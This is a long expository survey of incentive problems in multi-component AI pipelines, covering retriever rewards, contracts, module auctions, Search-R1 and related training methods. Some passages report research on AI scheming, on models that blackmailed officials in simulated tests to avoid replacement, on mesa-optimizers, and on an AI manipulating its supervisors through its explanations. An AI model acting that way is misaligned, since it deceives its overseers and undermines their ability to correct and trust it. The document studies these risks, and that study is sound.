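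If another search isn't possible, whether to guess or abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When a guess has a 10.9% chance of being right, abstaining is better if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.12 times the value of a right one.

We can use the same results to estimate how much work and delay further searches would add. The overall scores imply that the Qwen3 answerer rejected the evidence for roughly 13% of questions in Natural Questions and 27% in 2WikiMultihopQA. Allowing four more searches after each rejection would add at most about 0.5 searches per question on the first benchmark and 1.1 on the second. Only the rejected questions would be delayed, but they could take about twice as long because the searches run one after another and the answerer has to run again.

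Designs with more roles add more delay per round. In M-ASK, each search takes three model calls in sequence, to write the query, summarise the results and update the findings. The planner, the decision to stop and the final answer add three more, so two searches take nine calls. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this raises costs and may be unsuitable where users need quick replies, but they report no measurements of the delay.

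Whether a second round is worth its cost depends on the answerer's judgement. Suppose a round of searching finds sufficient evidence 60% of the time, and the answerer accepts 90% of sufficient evidence and 20% of insufficient evidence. (These figures are invented.) It accepts the first round's evidence in 0.54 + 0.08 = 62% of cases. If the pipeline searches once more in the other 38% and then has to answer from the new evidence, it ends with sufficient evidence in

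0.54 + 0.38 × 0.60 = 0.768

of cases, at an average of 1.38 rounds per question. Without the second round, the figure would be 0.60.

A rejected question is probably harder than average, so the second round may succeed less often. At a 30% success rate, the total falls to 0.654. The second round must also use different queries, or the retriever will return the same passages.

Over-abstention leads to more searches and makes them less useful. If the answerer accepts only 50% of sufficient evidence and 5% of insufficient evidence, it rejects 68% of the first round's results. With the original 60% success rate in both rounds, the pipeline now averages 1.68 rounds but ends with sufficient evidence in only 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.60 = 70.8% of cases, because it often discards good passages and replaces them with worse ones. Keeping the old passages alongside the new ones would prevent that loss but give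 the answerer more text to read.

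## Can prices, contracts or internal markets correct the incentives?

When an answerer abstains, the searcher gets a yes-or-no signal about its evidence. A price can also reflect how much harm the evidence did. Economists have three standard remedies for harm that a person's choices do to others, each with a counterpart in AI pipelines: charge the person for the harm, let the people affected bargain, or pay by results.

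### Charging for the harm

Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a government should tax a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does to others. In a pipeline, the tax is a deduction from a component's local reward.

In the passage-count example, moving from five passages to ten raises the retriever's recall by 0.08 and lowers system accuracy by 0.052. The full charge for that move is the recall gain plus the accuracy loss, or 0.132, so the retriever's reward falls by 0.052, the same as the system's. To set this charge, the builder has to run the answerer on both sets of passages to measure the harm. A program that does this could instead use the difference reward, which follows the same principle as Groves payments.

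A flat charge for each passage is cheaper, because the builder sets it once. The table shows the retriever's recall after three possible charges.

| Passages returned | Charge of 0.01 | Charge of 0.02 | Charge of 0.06 | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.595 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.624 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.572 |

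The retriever returns five passages at any charge between 0.016 and 0.05, so the price need not be exact. At 0.01 it still returns ten, and at 0.06 it returns three.

The right charge also depends on the rest of the system. The answerer that handles long contexts well does better with ten passages than with five, but a charge of 0.02 still leads the retriever to return five. A retriever could also halve the charge for two passages by joining them into one, though the answerer would still read the same text. Charging by the word would prevent that, but a short false passage can do more harm than a long irrelevant one.

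### Bargaining over the evidence

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected by an externality can often solve the problem themselves. If bargaining costs nothing and the law settles who has the right to do what, they will agree on whatever is worth most to them in total.

Suppose that over 1,000 questions, the answerer earns one point for each correct answer and the retriever earns half a point for each needed passage it finds. When the retriever returns five passages per question instead of ten, it loses 40 points and the answerer gains 52. If the answerer transfers 45 points to the retriever in exchange for the cut, both end up with more points than before.

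If the retriever earns a full point for each needed passage, it loses 80 points from the cut. The answerer can offer at most 52, so the retriever keeps sending ten passages and the system stays less accurate. Bargaining maximises the total that the components earn, which may not be what the builder wants. The retriever's income counts as a real benefit in that total when the components belong to two companies, but under one owner recall is only a stand-in for accuracy.

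A bargain must also be enforceable. The retriever must send five passages after receiving the payment, and the payment must affect what it learns. Learning components also start without knowing what each outcome is worth. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) cites earlier work in which two learning agents could fail to reach the best joint outcome without property rights, while suitable payments between them restored it.

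In Helou's model, a principal offers an agent a payment for each action. Suppose one action is worth 0.6 to the agent and 0.1 to the principal, and another is worth 0.4 and 0.8. A payment just above 0.2 makes the agent switch to the second action, which raises the total from 0.7 to 1.2. The principal first estimates the payments it needs and then uses them. Helou proves that the average shortfall from the best total shrinks towards zero if the agent learns and explores well enough. This is a long-run guarantee, and a builder may replace a component before the payments have settled.

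### Paying by outcome

A contract can tie pay to the result when nobody can observe the work itself. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a large gold find from one third to two thirds. A bonus for a large find is enough to make hard work worthwhile if

bonus × (chance with effort − chance without) ≥ cost of the effort

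A $100 bonus therefore covers an effort cost of up to about $33. In the example, the bonus raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

The contract works only if both sides can observe the result and the effort noticeably changes its probability. Suppose a searcher loses 0.01 for an extra query that raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.600 to 0.620. The bonus for a correct answer must be at least 0.5 to make the query worthwhile. If the query raises the chance only to 0.602, the bonus must be at least 5. A training program can award that many points at no expense, although the reward will then vary widely for reasons unrelated to the query. A company that buys searches from another would have to pay the bonus in money.

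### The principal-agent account

Rauba and colleagues apply this theory to a supervising agent that hands out subtasks. They argue that private information and conflicting goals together produce agency loss, the gap between the outcome the supervisor intended and the one it gets.

Subagents have private information for several reasons. A subagent reads documents and tool results that the supervisor has not seen. The supervisor's context window is too small to hold everything the subagents read, and reading it all would defeat the purpose of delegating. A subagent's written explanation may also not match the computation that produced its answer.

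Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection when an agent hides what kind of agent it is before it gets the job, and moral hazard when it hides what it does afterwards. Rauba and colleagues apply these terms to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. Adverse selection covers a model that behaves well in tests to gain trust that it will later abuse, while moral hazard covers one that already works against its supervisor in secret. They concede that the comparison is loose, because it is unclear what counts as entering a contract with an AI model.

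Much of the paper's evidence comes from simulated tests in which models acted against people, for instance by blackmailing officials to avoid replacement. The paper describes its discussion of models that supervise other models as forward-looking.

Many components have no goals of this kind. A trained reasoner, for example, adapts to rewards during training but may not respond to a bonus promised in its prompt. Rauba and colleagues respond to doubts about rationality by arguing that such agents fit the theory better than people do, because developers explicitly train them to optimize objectives. But training on a reward only makes the rewarded behavior more common. It doesn't show that the model will pursue the reward in a new situation.

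For such components, a contract can work only through the training program or the engineer. The theory still explains why a poor local reward does more harm when nobody can check the work. Its results on attracting workers matter less, because components don't choose whether to take part.

Handoffs can lose information even when no aims conflict, as in the experiments by Bu and colleagues, where a bonus would not have restored the missing text. Rauba and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that private information causes no problem if goals fully agree, because the agents then report truthfully.

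A self-interested supervisor also needs incentives. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a designer who pays a supervising agent to monitor a team of workers. More monitoring shows the workers' performance more clearly, but the designer must then set incentives for the supervisor as well as the workers. Ray proves that when conditions change, the designer should adjust the size of the team and leave the workers' incentives unchanged. The proof assumes identical workers who respond to financial rewards, and Ray leaves tests on real systems to future research.

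### Shared prices for compute, delay and risk

A charge on one component can conflict with the charges on others. Zhu's *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Designed as Marginal Token Allocators*, a position paper without experiments, follows a developer's request to fix a failing test through four layers. A router chooses a model, the agent built on that model decides whether to read, plan, edit or test, a serving system schedules the computation, and a training pipeline decides whether to learn from the record.

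Each layer has information about only some of the costs. The user knows what the task is worth, the operator knows what the hardware costs, the service agreement determines the cost of delay, and the safety team deals with wrong actions. A router that saves money by choosing a weak model may lead the agent to use more tokens on checking, and the extra checks wait in the queue behind other traffic. Zhu's own term for these costs is "unpriced externalities".

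Zhu proposes that all four layers spend the next token wherever this value is highest:

V × ΔQ − ΔC − λ × ΔL − ρ × ΔR

V is the task's value and ΔQ is the gain in quality. ΔC, ΔL and ΔR are the added compute cost, delay and risk of a wrong action, and λ and ρ are the prices of delay and risk.

In Zhu's example, a cheap model has a quality of 0.7 and costs 1, while an expensive one has a quality of 0.9 and costs 5. If delay and risk are left out, the expensive model is worthwhile when 0.2 × V is more than 4, so when the task is worth more than 20. Now suppose the cheap model takes a wrong action 5% of the time and the expensive one 1%, with a risk price of 50. The expensive model avoids 50 × 0.04 = 2 in expected harm, so the threshold falls to

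V = (4 − 2) / 0.2 = 10

A task worth 15 goes to the cheap model under the first calculation and to the expensive one under the second.

The threshold depends heavily on the price of risk. It is 15 at a price of 25 and zero at a price of 100, where every task goes to the expensive model. Estimates of rare harms can easily be wrong by a factor of two. For rare actions with severe consequences, Zhu recommends replacing the average harm with a measure that gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

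Users can also manipulate a router. A developer who knows how the router judges requests can word an easy request to look hard and get the stronger model. Zhu proposes letting users choose from a menu in which stronger models cost more, so that their choice shows how much the task is worth to them.

Zhu argues that if every layer acts on the same complete set of prices, no reallocation of tokens can help one layer without hurting another. This result from welfare economics assumes that nobody games the system and that the production possibilities are convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two workable plans also works. Zhu acknowledges that markets for language models do not fully meet either condition. Convexity can fail in the coordination trap, for example, because a mixture of two message formats works worse than either alone.

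Each layer also needs a value for ΔQ, its own effect on quality, which depends on the other layers. The price of compute doesn't indicate whether the answerer can use a retriever's extra passages. Shared prices could therefore make each layer account for compute, delay and risk, but the builder would still need credit assignment to find out what each component adds to the answer.

### Auctions between modules

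Components can also set prices themselves by trading. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) traces this idea to John Holland's 1985 bucket brigade, in which modules bid for the right to act next. The winner pays its bid to the module that acted before it, changes the state of the problem, then collects the next winner's bid. These payments pass a reward at the end of the task back to the modules that made it possible.

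Baum's 1996 Hayek system added entry and bankruptcy, so new modules could join and those that ran out of money had to leave. Baum also observed that a module's ideal bid is the total reward the system can expect if that module acts now and the best modules act afterwards.

Such a market could solve the passage-count problem without anyone measuring the harm separately. If an answerer earns one point for each correct answer, the right to answer is worth 0.624 points with five passages and 0.572 with ten. When several equally good answerers compete for that right, their bids approach these values, so the retriever earns more by returning five passages rather than ten.

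In the bucket brigade, the winner pays its own bid, so it gains by bidding less than the job is worth. Chang and colleagues instead use a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A module's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it wins, so in a single auction it can't do better than bid its true value.

In a chain of these auctions, the previous module may receive the highest bid while the winner pays only the second-highest. If those bids are 0.6 and 0.2, the previous module receives 0.4 that no one paid. The winner could bid 100 and still pay 0.2, and earlier modules would then learn to hand their work to whichever module overbids the most. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Overbidding can also keep a better module out. If two modules value the job at 1 and 2, it is an equilibrium for the first to bid 100 and the second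 to bid 0, because the second would have to pay 100 to win.

Chang and colleagues' remedy is to give every module a clone with the same ability. The best module then always faces a rival that values the job equally, and when both bid honestly, the winner pays exactly what the previous module receives. The researchers prove that honest bidding by every module is a Nash equilibrium and leads the whole system to the best policy, but not that training will reach this equilibrium.

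In one experiment, the system started at one end of a row of six positions and received a reward of 0.8 for reaching the other end. Without clones, the modules failed to learn the best policy under any of three payment rules. Clones alone were not enough, because bids were partly random and two clones could bid differently. When the winner paid the second-highest bid but the previous module received the highest, the module for moving away from the goal still outbid the module for moving towards it. The modules learned fastest when they had clones and the previous module received exactly what the winner paid, which was the second-highest bid.

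In another test, modules chose two of six transformations to restore shifted and rotated handwritten digits so that a fixed classifier could read them. The average reward was 0.933 out of 1. In a navigation task, the market adapted to a new goal faster than a single controller that chose among the same trained skills. These were small problems with ready-made skills, and none of the modules was a language model. A language model might have to read the whole state before it could bid, so an auction among ten models could require ten readings for a single action.

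Clones can also collude. If two clones both value a job at 0.6 but one bids 0, the other wins the job and pays nothing. Under the balanced payment rule, the previous module then receives nothing for good work. In the runs without clones, bids under that rule similarly fell to nearly zero for lack of competition.

### A public-goods game for language models

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, tested an economic reward on language models. In a public-goods game, each player bears the cost of its own contribution while everyone shares the benefit, which invites the same free-riding as in Holmstrom's teams. Their method, MAC-SPGG, puts three models in a line. Each model reads either the previous output or all the earlier ones, and the last output is the system's answer. The reward of component i is

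R_i = −ℓ_i + (ρ / n) × C − P (only if C < B) + γ × (c_i / B) × C

Here ℓ_i is the cost of writing the output, n the number of components, C the score of the final answer, B the passing score, P a penalty for failing to reach it, and c_i the score of the component's own output. The numbers ρ and γ set the size of the shared reward and of a bonus for individual contributions. (This ρ is unrelated to Zhu's price of risk.)

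Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and P are large enough, the game has a single equilibrium, in which every component contributes and the task succeeds. Part of that conclusion follows from their assumption that any output scores above zero, which they make because a language model always writes something.

The bonus also brings back a local reward. Suppose the passing score is 0.8, ρ / n is one third and γ is 0.5. If the first model writes a complete draft that scores 0.9 on its own, the final answer scores 0.80. If it writes notes that score only 0.4 on their own, the final answer scores 0.85. Before costs, the model earns 0.72 for the draft and 0.50 for the notes, so training favours the draft even though the notes lead to a better answer. (These numbers are invented.)

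The experiments used three models, one with 1.7 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. Each model had a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that chose settings to guide the model's output. The best rival in the table is the other small-model method that scored highest.

| Benchmark | Reads previous output | Reads all earlier outputs | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming | 67.07 | 73.78 | 72.6 (Llama alone) |
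| MMLU, general knowledge | 75 | 69 | 71 (majority vote) |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 95 | 93 | 92 (Qwen alone) |
| SummEval, summaries (0 to 5) | 4.449 | 4.728 | 4.677 (Qwen alone) |

MAC-SPGG did best on every benchmark, but only if one picks the better reading rule each time. Its lead on HumanEval was about two problems out of 164. GSM8K accuracy fell to between 61% and 72% when the smallest model came last. MAC-SPGG used fewer tokens per task than the other multi-model methods.

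Switching the mechanism off had a much larger effect. Three copies of Qwen in a chain scored 74% to 77% on GSM8K without it and 94% to 95% with it. But one copy alone scored 89% without worked examples in the prompt, so most of the improvement made up for accuracy that the untrained chain had lost. Because the test switched off the whole mechanism at once, it doesn't show whether the bonus helped or whether training on the final score alone would have done as well.

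### Components that belong to different firms

When one company owns the whole pipeline, prices between components are only bookkeeping. The company can inspect the components, change their rewards and rerun them on the same question, so an internal market is worth its extra computation only if it works better than simpler fixes. When the components belong to different firms, a buyer usually can't retrain the seller's model or search its private documents. The firms also have real financial interests, so they need a price or contract anyway.

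Selling evidence is difficult because a buyer can't judge a document without reading it, and has little reason to pay once it has. Yao, Barahimi and Ravi (2026), in *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents*, propose a protocol for this exchange that needs no trusted intermediary:

1. Each seller finds a document for the buyer's query and sends it in encrypted form.
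2. The buyer computes a relevance score and a digital fingerprint from the encrypted document. The two sides must cooperate to decrypt these results, and the text stays hidden.
3. The chosen seller encrypts its document with a new key and proves that the key will unlock a document with the same fingerprint.
4. The buyer locks its payment in a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The seller can collect the money only by publishing the key, and the buyer gets a refund if the seller does not do so in time.

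The design seems too slow for ordinary documents, although Yao and colleagues call it practical. In their tests, computing the fingerprint of a 32-byte input, shorter than most sentences, took 86.72 seconds. The time grew roughly in proportion to the length, so a 2,000-byte passage would take about an hour and a half. Locking and collecting the payment took another 25 seconds on a public test network and cost a few cents.

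The protocol guarantees that the buyer receives the document it scored, but not that the document is true or useful. A seller could write text that scores well on relevance and still misleads the answerer. The tests used random data and a very simple scoring rule, so they don't show how well the market would choose evidence. The security analysis also assumes that nobody colludes, but two sellers could agree to supply the same false claim and make it look independently confirmed.

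Paying for correct answers would reward useful documents more directly, but the firms would have to agree on which answers were correct and what caused the errors. A buyer could save money by claiming that a good answer was wrong, and even impartial experts often disagree about which step caused a failure. As a compromise, the buyer could pay a fixed price and rerun a small random sample of questions without the seller's documents. The firms could then use the difference in accuracy to set the price of the next contract, if the seller can check how the buyer ran the test.

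## Does merging the components solve the problem?

Prices, contracts and difference rewards all leave the components separate. A builder can instead train one model to search, reason and answer in a single continuous text. The model then writes its answer with all the search results and its own earlier reasoning in its context, so there is no fixed handoff. It can also reverse an early choice.

The earlier chain of sub-questions, which started correctly 80% of the time and succeeded about 69% of the time overall, gives an idea of what this could be worth. Suppose a merged model notices half of its wrong first sub-questions when it reads the search results, and its second attempt is right 80% of the time. The first step then succeeds with probability

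0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.88

and the chain succeeds about 75% of the time. A pipeline with a return channel could make the same correction, but the builder would have to design the channel in advance.

### Search-R1

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained a merged model by reinforcement learning. For each training question, the process runs as follows:

1. The prompt asks the model to reason first, and then to search if it lacks some knowledge or answer if it doesn't.
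2. The model writes until it completes a search query or an answer.
3. After a query, the program runs the search and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues from there.
4. If the model has written neither a query nor an answer, the program adds a sentence telling it to rethink.
5. The run ends when the model answers or reaches the limit on its number of actions.
6. The answer earns 1 if it exactly matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise.
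7. PPO or GRPO adjusts the weights to make successful runs more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The last step applies only to words the model wrote. The retrieved passages are part of the same text, so without this restriction training would also change how likely the model is to produce them.

On seven question-answering benchmarks, Jin and colleagues report average relative improvements over retrieval-based methods of 41% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The methods that searched all used the same retriever, but the baselines among them relied on prompting, and the only baseline trained by reinforcement learning couldn't search. The results therefore support training a model to search, but they don't show that a merged model does better than separate components trained on the same reward.

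*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) finds that the prompt template, reward function and optimiser used in training all affect the accuracy, stability and running cost of deep research agents. Its improved version of Search-R1 changes all three. A system that outperforms the original Search-R1 may therefore do so partly because it was better tuned.

### Shared weights, context and reward

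Merging can mean three things. Components share weights if they run on the same trained model, context if each can read what the others have read and written, and reward if each receives the score of the final answer. The table shows how some of the systems in earlier sections combine these kinds of sharing.

| System | Weights | Context | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Shared | Shared | Shared |
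| DART | Shared model, separate adapters | Shared | Shared |
| MMOA-RAG | Shared | Separate | Shared, apart from small penalties |
| DAC, main version | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Cao and colleagues' pipelines | Separate | Separate | Shared |

A shared reward removes incentive externalities, and a shared context removes information loss at handoffs. Shared weights do neither. All the stages in Bu and colleagues' experiments ran on the same model, but information was still lost between them.

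Sharing a context also means that irrelevant passages and abandoned lines of reasoning stay in the text, where they can distract the model. A separate answerer can start from a selection that leaves them out.

### Merged and separated designs compared

DAC scored higher than Search-R1 in Park and colleagues' tests. But DAC separates both the contexts and the rewards, so this comparison alone doesn't show which separation helped.

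In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) kept the weights and context shared and changed only the reward. They first trained models on exact match alone, as in Search-R1, and looked for three search faults: not searching, repeating a query, and writing an invalid query. With the 3-billion-parameter model, 23.4% of runs had at least one fault. The retrieved text contained the answer in 43.2% of the faulty runs and 64.5% of the others, and the final answer was right in 19.8% and 52.0%, respectively.

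Hard questions may cause both bad searches and wrong answers, so the faults probably explain only part of that gap. The three faults were also absent from two thirds of the smaller model's failures to find the answer and four fifths of the 7-billion-parameter model's.

Their remedy, DeSA, trains the same model in two stages, first rewarding it for retrieving text that contains the correct answer and then for answering correctly. With the smaller model, the share of faulty runs fell to 7.0% and the share of runs that found the answer rose from 59.5% to 64.5%. Wang and colleagues report that final accuracy beat strong baselines trained only on answers by 8.0% with the smaller model and 5.6% with the larger. DeSA also outperformed training on both rewards at once.

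Credit assignment is therefore still a problem inside a merged model, because a reward for the final answer also discourages good searches whose results the model misreads. DeSA's first stage avoids this by using a local reward for search. That reward does not penalize clutter in the search results, but the second stage can correct for this.

Other evidence favours merging. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared systems that answer questions in conversation. Search-R1 and three other agents that use a search engine as they reason did better than three pipelines whose developers had tuned retrieval and answering separately. The agents and pipelines differ in many ways besides merging. Search-R1 did poorly where the answers were long, which the paper attributes to a lack of intermediate rewards.

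### Subgoals inside one agent

Merging the components removes the divisions their builder chose, but a model that faces a hard problem still has to break it up. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss what can then go wrong in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They use the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of ensuring that an agent's parts don't work at cross purposes.

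One of their examples is an agent that builds houses. It should not create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs, since the best possible staircase might take up the whole living room. The sub-agent should care about stairs only as part of a house. But if it had to pursue the entire goal of a good house, it would be a second house-builder inside the first, and dividing the job would have achieved nothing.

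Suppose a house has six parts, with ten possible designs for each. Choosing each part separately takes 60 evaluations. Judging every staircase by the best house that could contain it would require considering a million combinations.

Sub-agents therefore need simpler goals, and a simpler goal can differ from the real one. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can get a subsystem to do its job rather than convince the rest of the system that it is doing so. The same problem arises in pipelines, where a searcher rewarded whenever the answerer accepted its evidence could succeed with good evidence or with evidence that merely looked good. Demski and Garrabrant also warn against designs that work only when the parts are about equally capable. That warning applies to Cao and colleagues' decomposition pipeline, where a much stronger reasoner took over the answerer's work.

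Training a component in advance makes it easier to account for the component's effect on the whole system's output. A training program can score that output and reward the component for its contribution, as a difference reward does. The component then doesn't have to evaluate the whole output while it works, although what it learned may suit only the kinds of task it was trained on.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that the problem may be manageable for parts that people design and for subgoals that an agent sets explicitly. They are more concerned about parts that nobody designed. Training searches a vast range of possible models, and the one it finds may contain a mesa-optimizer, their term for a process that optimises for something other than the training objective. Their example is evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced organisms that want many other things.

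This concern may apply more strongly to a merged model, because an inspector has no messages between specified components to read. But the essay relies on theory and the comparison with evolution, not experiments with trained models, so it does not establish how likely the problem is.

### "Reward Is Not Enough"

In 2021, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind argued in the paper *Reward Is Enough* that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence. Steven Byrnes replied in the essay *Reward Is Not Enough* that different parts of one agent may need different training signals.

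Byrnes's first example is a young bird that has to learn to sing and decide how much time to spend practising. For the bird to improve its singing, a better song should bring more reward. But the worse the bird sings, the more it needs to practise, so practice should be more rewarding when the song is bad. Rewarding improvement doesn't resolve the conflict, because a bird that improves slowly would lose interest when it should keep practising. His solution, which he says also evolved, is to send separate signals to the part of the brain that controls the song and the part that controls whether the bird practises.

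His second example concerns perception. A camper called Ned hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If his whole brain then changed in whatever way made such a bad experience less likely, he might sensibly avoid camping in the outback. But he might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he heard the sound, or to stop recognising spiders. Byrnes concludes that perception should learn from accuracy, not from how pleasant the results are.

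A merged search agent may have a similar problem. If only correct answers earn a reward, the model earns nothing for reporting that its evidence is too weak, while a guess is sometimes right. Training then discourages abstention even when the model assesses the evidence accurately.

Byrnes's third example is a future AI system that designs solar panels and explains its work to people. If the same signal trains both designing and explaining, and the system comes to care too much about the panel, it may choose its words to manipulate its supervisors. He would train the choice of words separately, for clear and honest communication, but says he has no specific plan for doing so.

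In the online discussion of *reward is not enough*, one reader objected that evolution could balance conflicting signals over millions of birds in a stable environment, but that human designers couldn't do so safely in a system whose parts and surroundings change quickly. Byrnes conceded that this was possible, but replied that such conflicts are probably unavoidable, since any system that trains or monitors an AI is also a process aimed at influencing it.

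Another reader suggested that an agent with one reward and enough experience would learn that practice is worthwhile, and that it should respond to threats by changing its behaviour instead of its perception. Byrnes answered that a mistaken perception can raise the reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward to avoid it. The reader later withdrew most of the objection, explaining that it depended on a perfect reward signal.

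Years later, another reader called the essay prescient because current AI systems learn mostly by prediction, with a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning. That supports part of Byrnes's argument. But developers often apply both kinds of training to the same weights, whereas he wants some parts of the system to be ones the main reward cannot change.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a separate response to Silver and colleagues, objects to reducing several aims to one number and recommends rewards with multiple objectives. This would divide the reward by aim, but not necessarily by component.

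Different goals inside one system need not cause conflict. Byrnes says he could happily use the chess program AlphaZero without wanting it to share his goals, because the program is limited. He says he would want an arbitrarily powerful goal-seeking agent to share his goals.

### What separation protects

Separate components are easier to replace, and skills learned in a merged model may not carry over to another system. Jiang and colleagues passed the documents Search-R1 had found to a separate 7-billion-parameter answerer. On average, 28.2% of its answers were exactly correct, only 1.5 points more than after one plain search and slightly less than with a reranker.

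Separation can also make checks more independent. Suppose an answerer is wrong 20% of the time, and a checker that reads the evidence afresh misses a quarter of its errors. Only 5% of answers are then wrong and undetected. If the checker also reads the answerer's reasoning and repeats its mistake in half of those cases, the figure rises to

0.20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.125

These numbers are invented, and a separate checker does not guarantee independent errors, since the same passages can distract both models.

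Separate contexts can also make the intermediate steps more informative. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a method that split a question into sub-questions and answered each in its own context. They shortened the written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the written reasoning. Answering the sub-questions separately made the reasoning considerably more faithful by these tests, but lost some of the accuracy gained from step-by-step reasoning.

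Radhakrishnan and colleagues prompted the components rather than training them on the final score. When Cao and colleagues later did train them on it, the reasoner learned to write answers into the sub-questions, so separate contexts alone did not keep the steps informative. The loss of accuracy is consistent with Bu and colleagues' results. Giving every stage the original question reduces the loss, but also lets a later stage skip the intermediate steps and answer directly.

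### When several copies can do more than one

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) gives a different reason to keep components separate. It examines when several copies of one model, each with its own prompt, can together produce an output that no single prompt could get from one copy.

They represent an output as a list x of non-negative numbers, such as how much a reading list covers each of several topics. The limits of the model's ability are linear constraints, written Cx ≤ 0. A prompt acts as a reward that depends on a few coarse features of the output:

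F_j(x) = f_j(α_j1 × x_1 + … + α_jM × x_M)

Each function f_j increases with the sum inside it. The weights α determine how much each part of the output adds to each feature. The reward never falls when all the features rise. The model chooses the output with the highest reward among those that meet its constraints and whose entries sum to at most a budget E.

Suppose there are three topics and two features, x_1 + 0.6 × x_3 and x_2 + 0.6 × x_3, with a budget of 1 and no constraints. The builder wants an even mix of the first two topics, (½, ½, 0), which scores 0.5 on both features. The output (0, 0, 1) scores 0.6 on both, so no prompt makes the model produce the mix. But a prompt that rewards only the first feature produces (1, 0, 0), and one that rewards only the second produces (0, 1, 0). Averaging the two outputs gives the mix.

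Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that there are only certain ways in which combining outputs can expand what a builder can obtain. One is feasibility expansion, where the combined output breaks a constraint that a single copy of the model must obey. For example, suppose a model can't make a good point without also making one of two kinds of error. If two copies make the same good point but different errors, keeping only what their outputs share removes the errors.

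Otherwise, the combined output must differ from each original output in at least one of two ways. Support expansion means that it includes something the original lacked, as in the mix of topics. Binding-set contraction means that it leaves room under a constraint the original only just satisfied. For example, suppose the two features are x_1 + 0.2 × x_3 and x_2 + 0.2 × x_3, and the constraint is x_1 + x_2 ≤ x_3. With a budget of 2, one prompt gives (1, 0, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1), and their common part is (0, 0, 1). No single prompt can produce that output, because (¼, ¼, ½) uses the same budget and scores 0.35 on both features instead of 0.2.

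Feasibility expansion alone guarantees a new output for some set of feature weights. The other two mechanisms do not, and the paper gives stronger conditions that are necessary and sufficient. It follows that keeping only the common parts never helps if the model has no constraints. Adding different parts together can help even without constraints, if the prompts are too coarse to describe what the builder wants.

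An experiment with GPT-4o-mini illustrates the last point. The target was a list of papers divided between complexity theory and macroeconomics, but the prompts could mention only computer science theory and economics. Combining lists from two separate copies gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, while the closest result from any single prompt was 74% and 0%. When the prompt could name the two narrower topics, one copy produced an even split. Using separate copies had compensated for vague prompts, and a more precise prompt also worked.

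The theorem assumes that identical models always choose the output with the highest reward, and that each copy's reward depends only on its own output. It therefore applies to copies working in parallel, but not to a retriever whose passages become an answerer's input. It also only addresses which outputs are obtainable, so a builder would still have to measure whether extra copies raise accuracy enough to justify running them.
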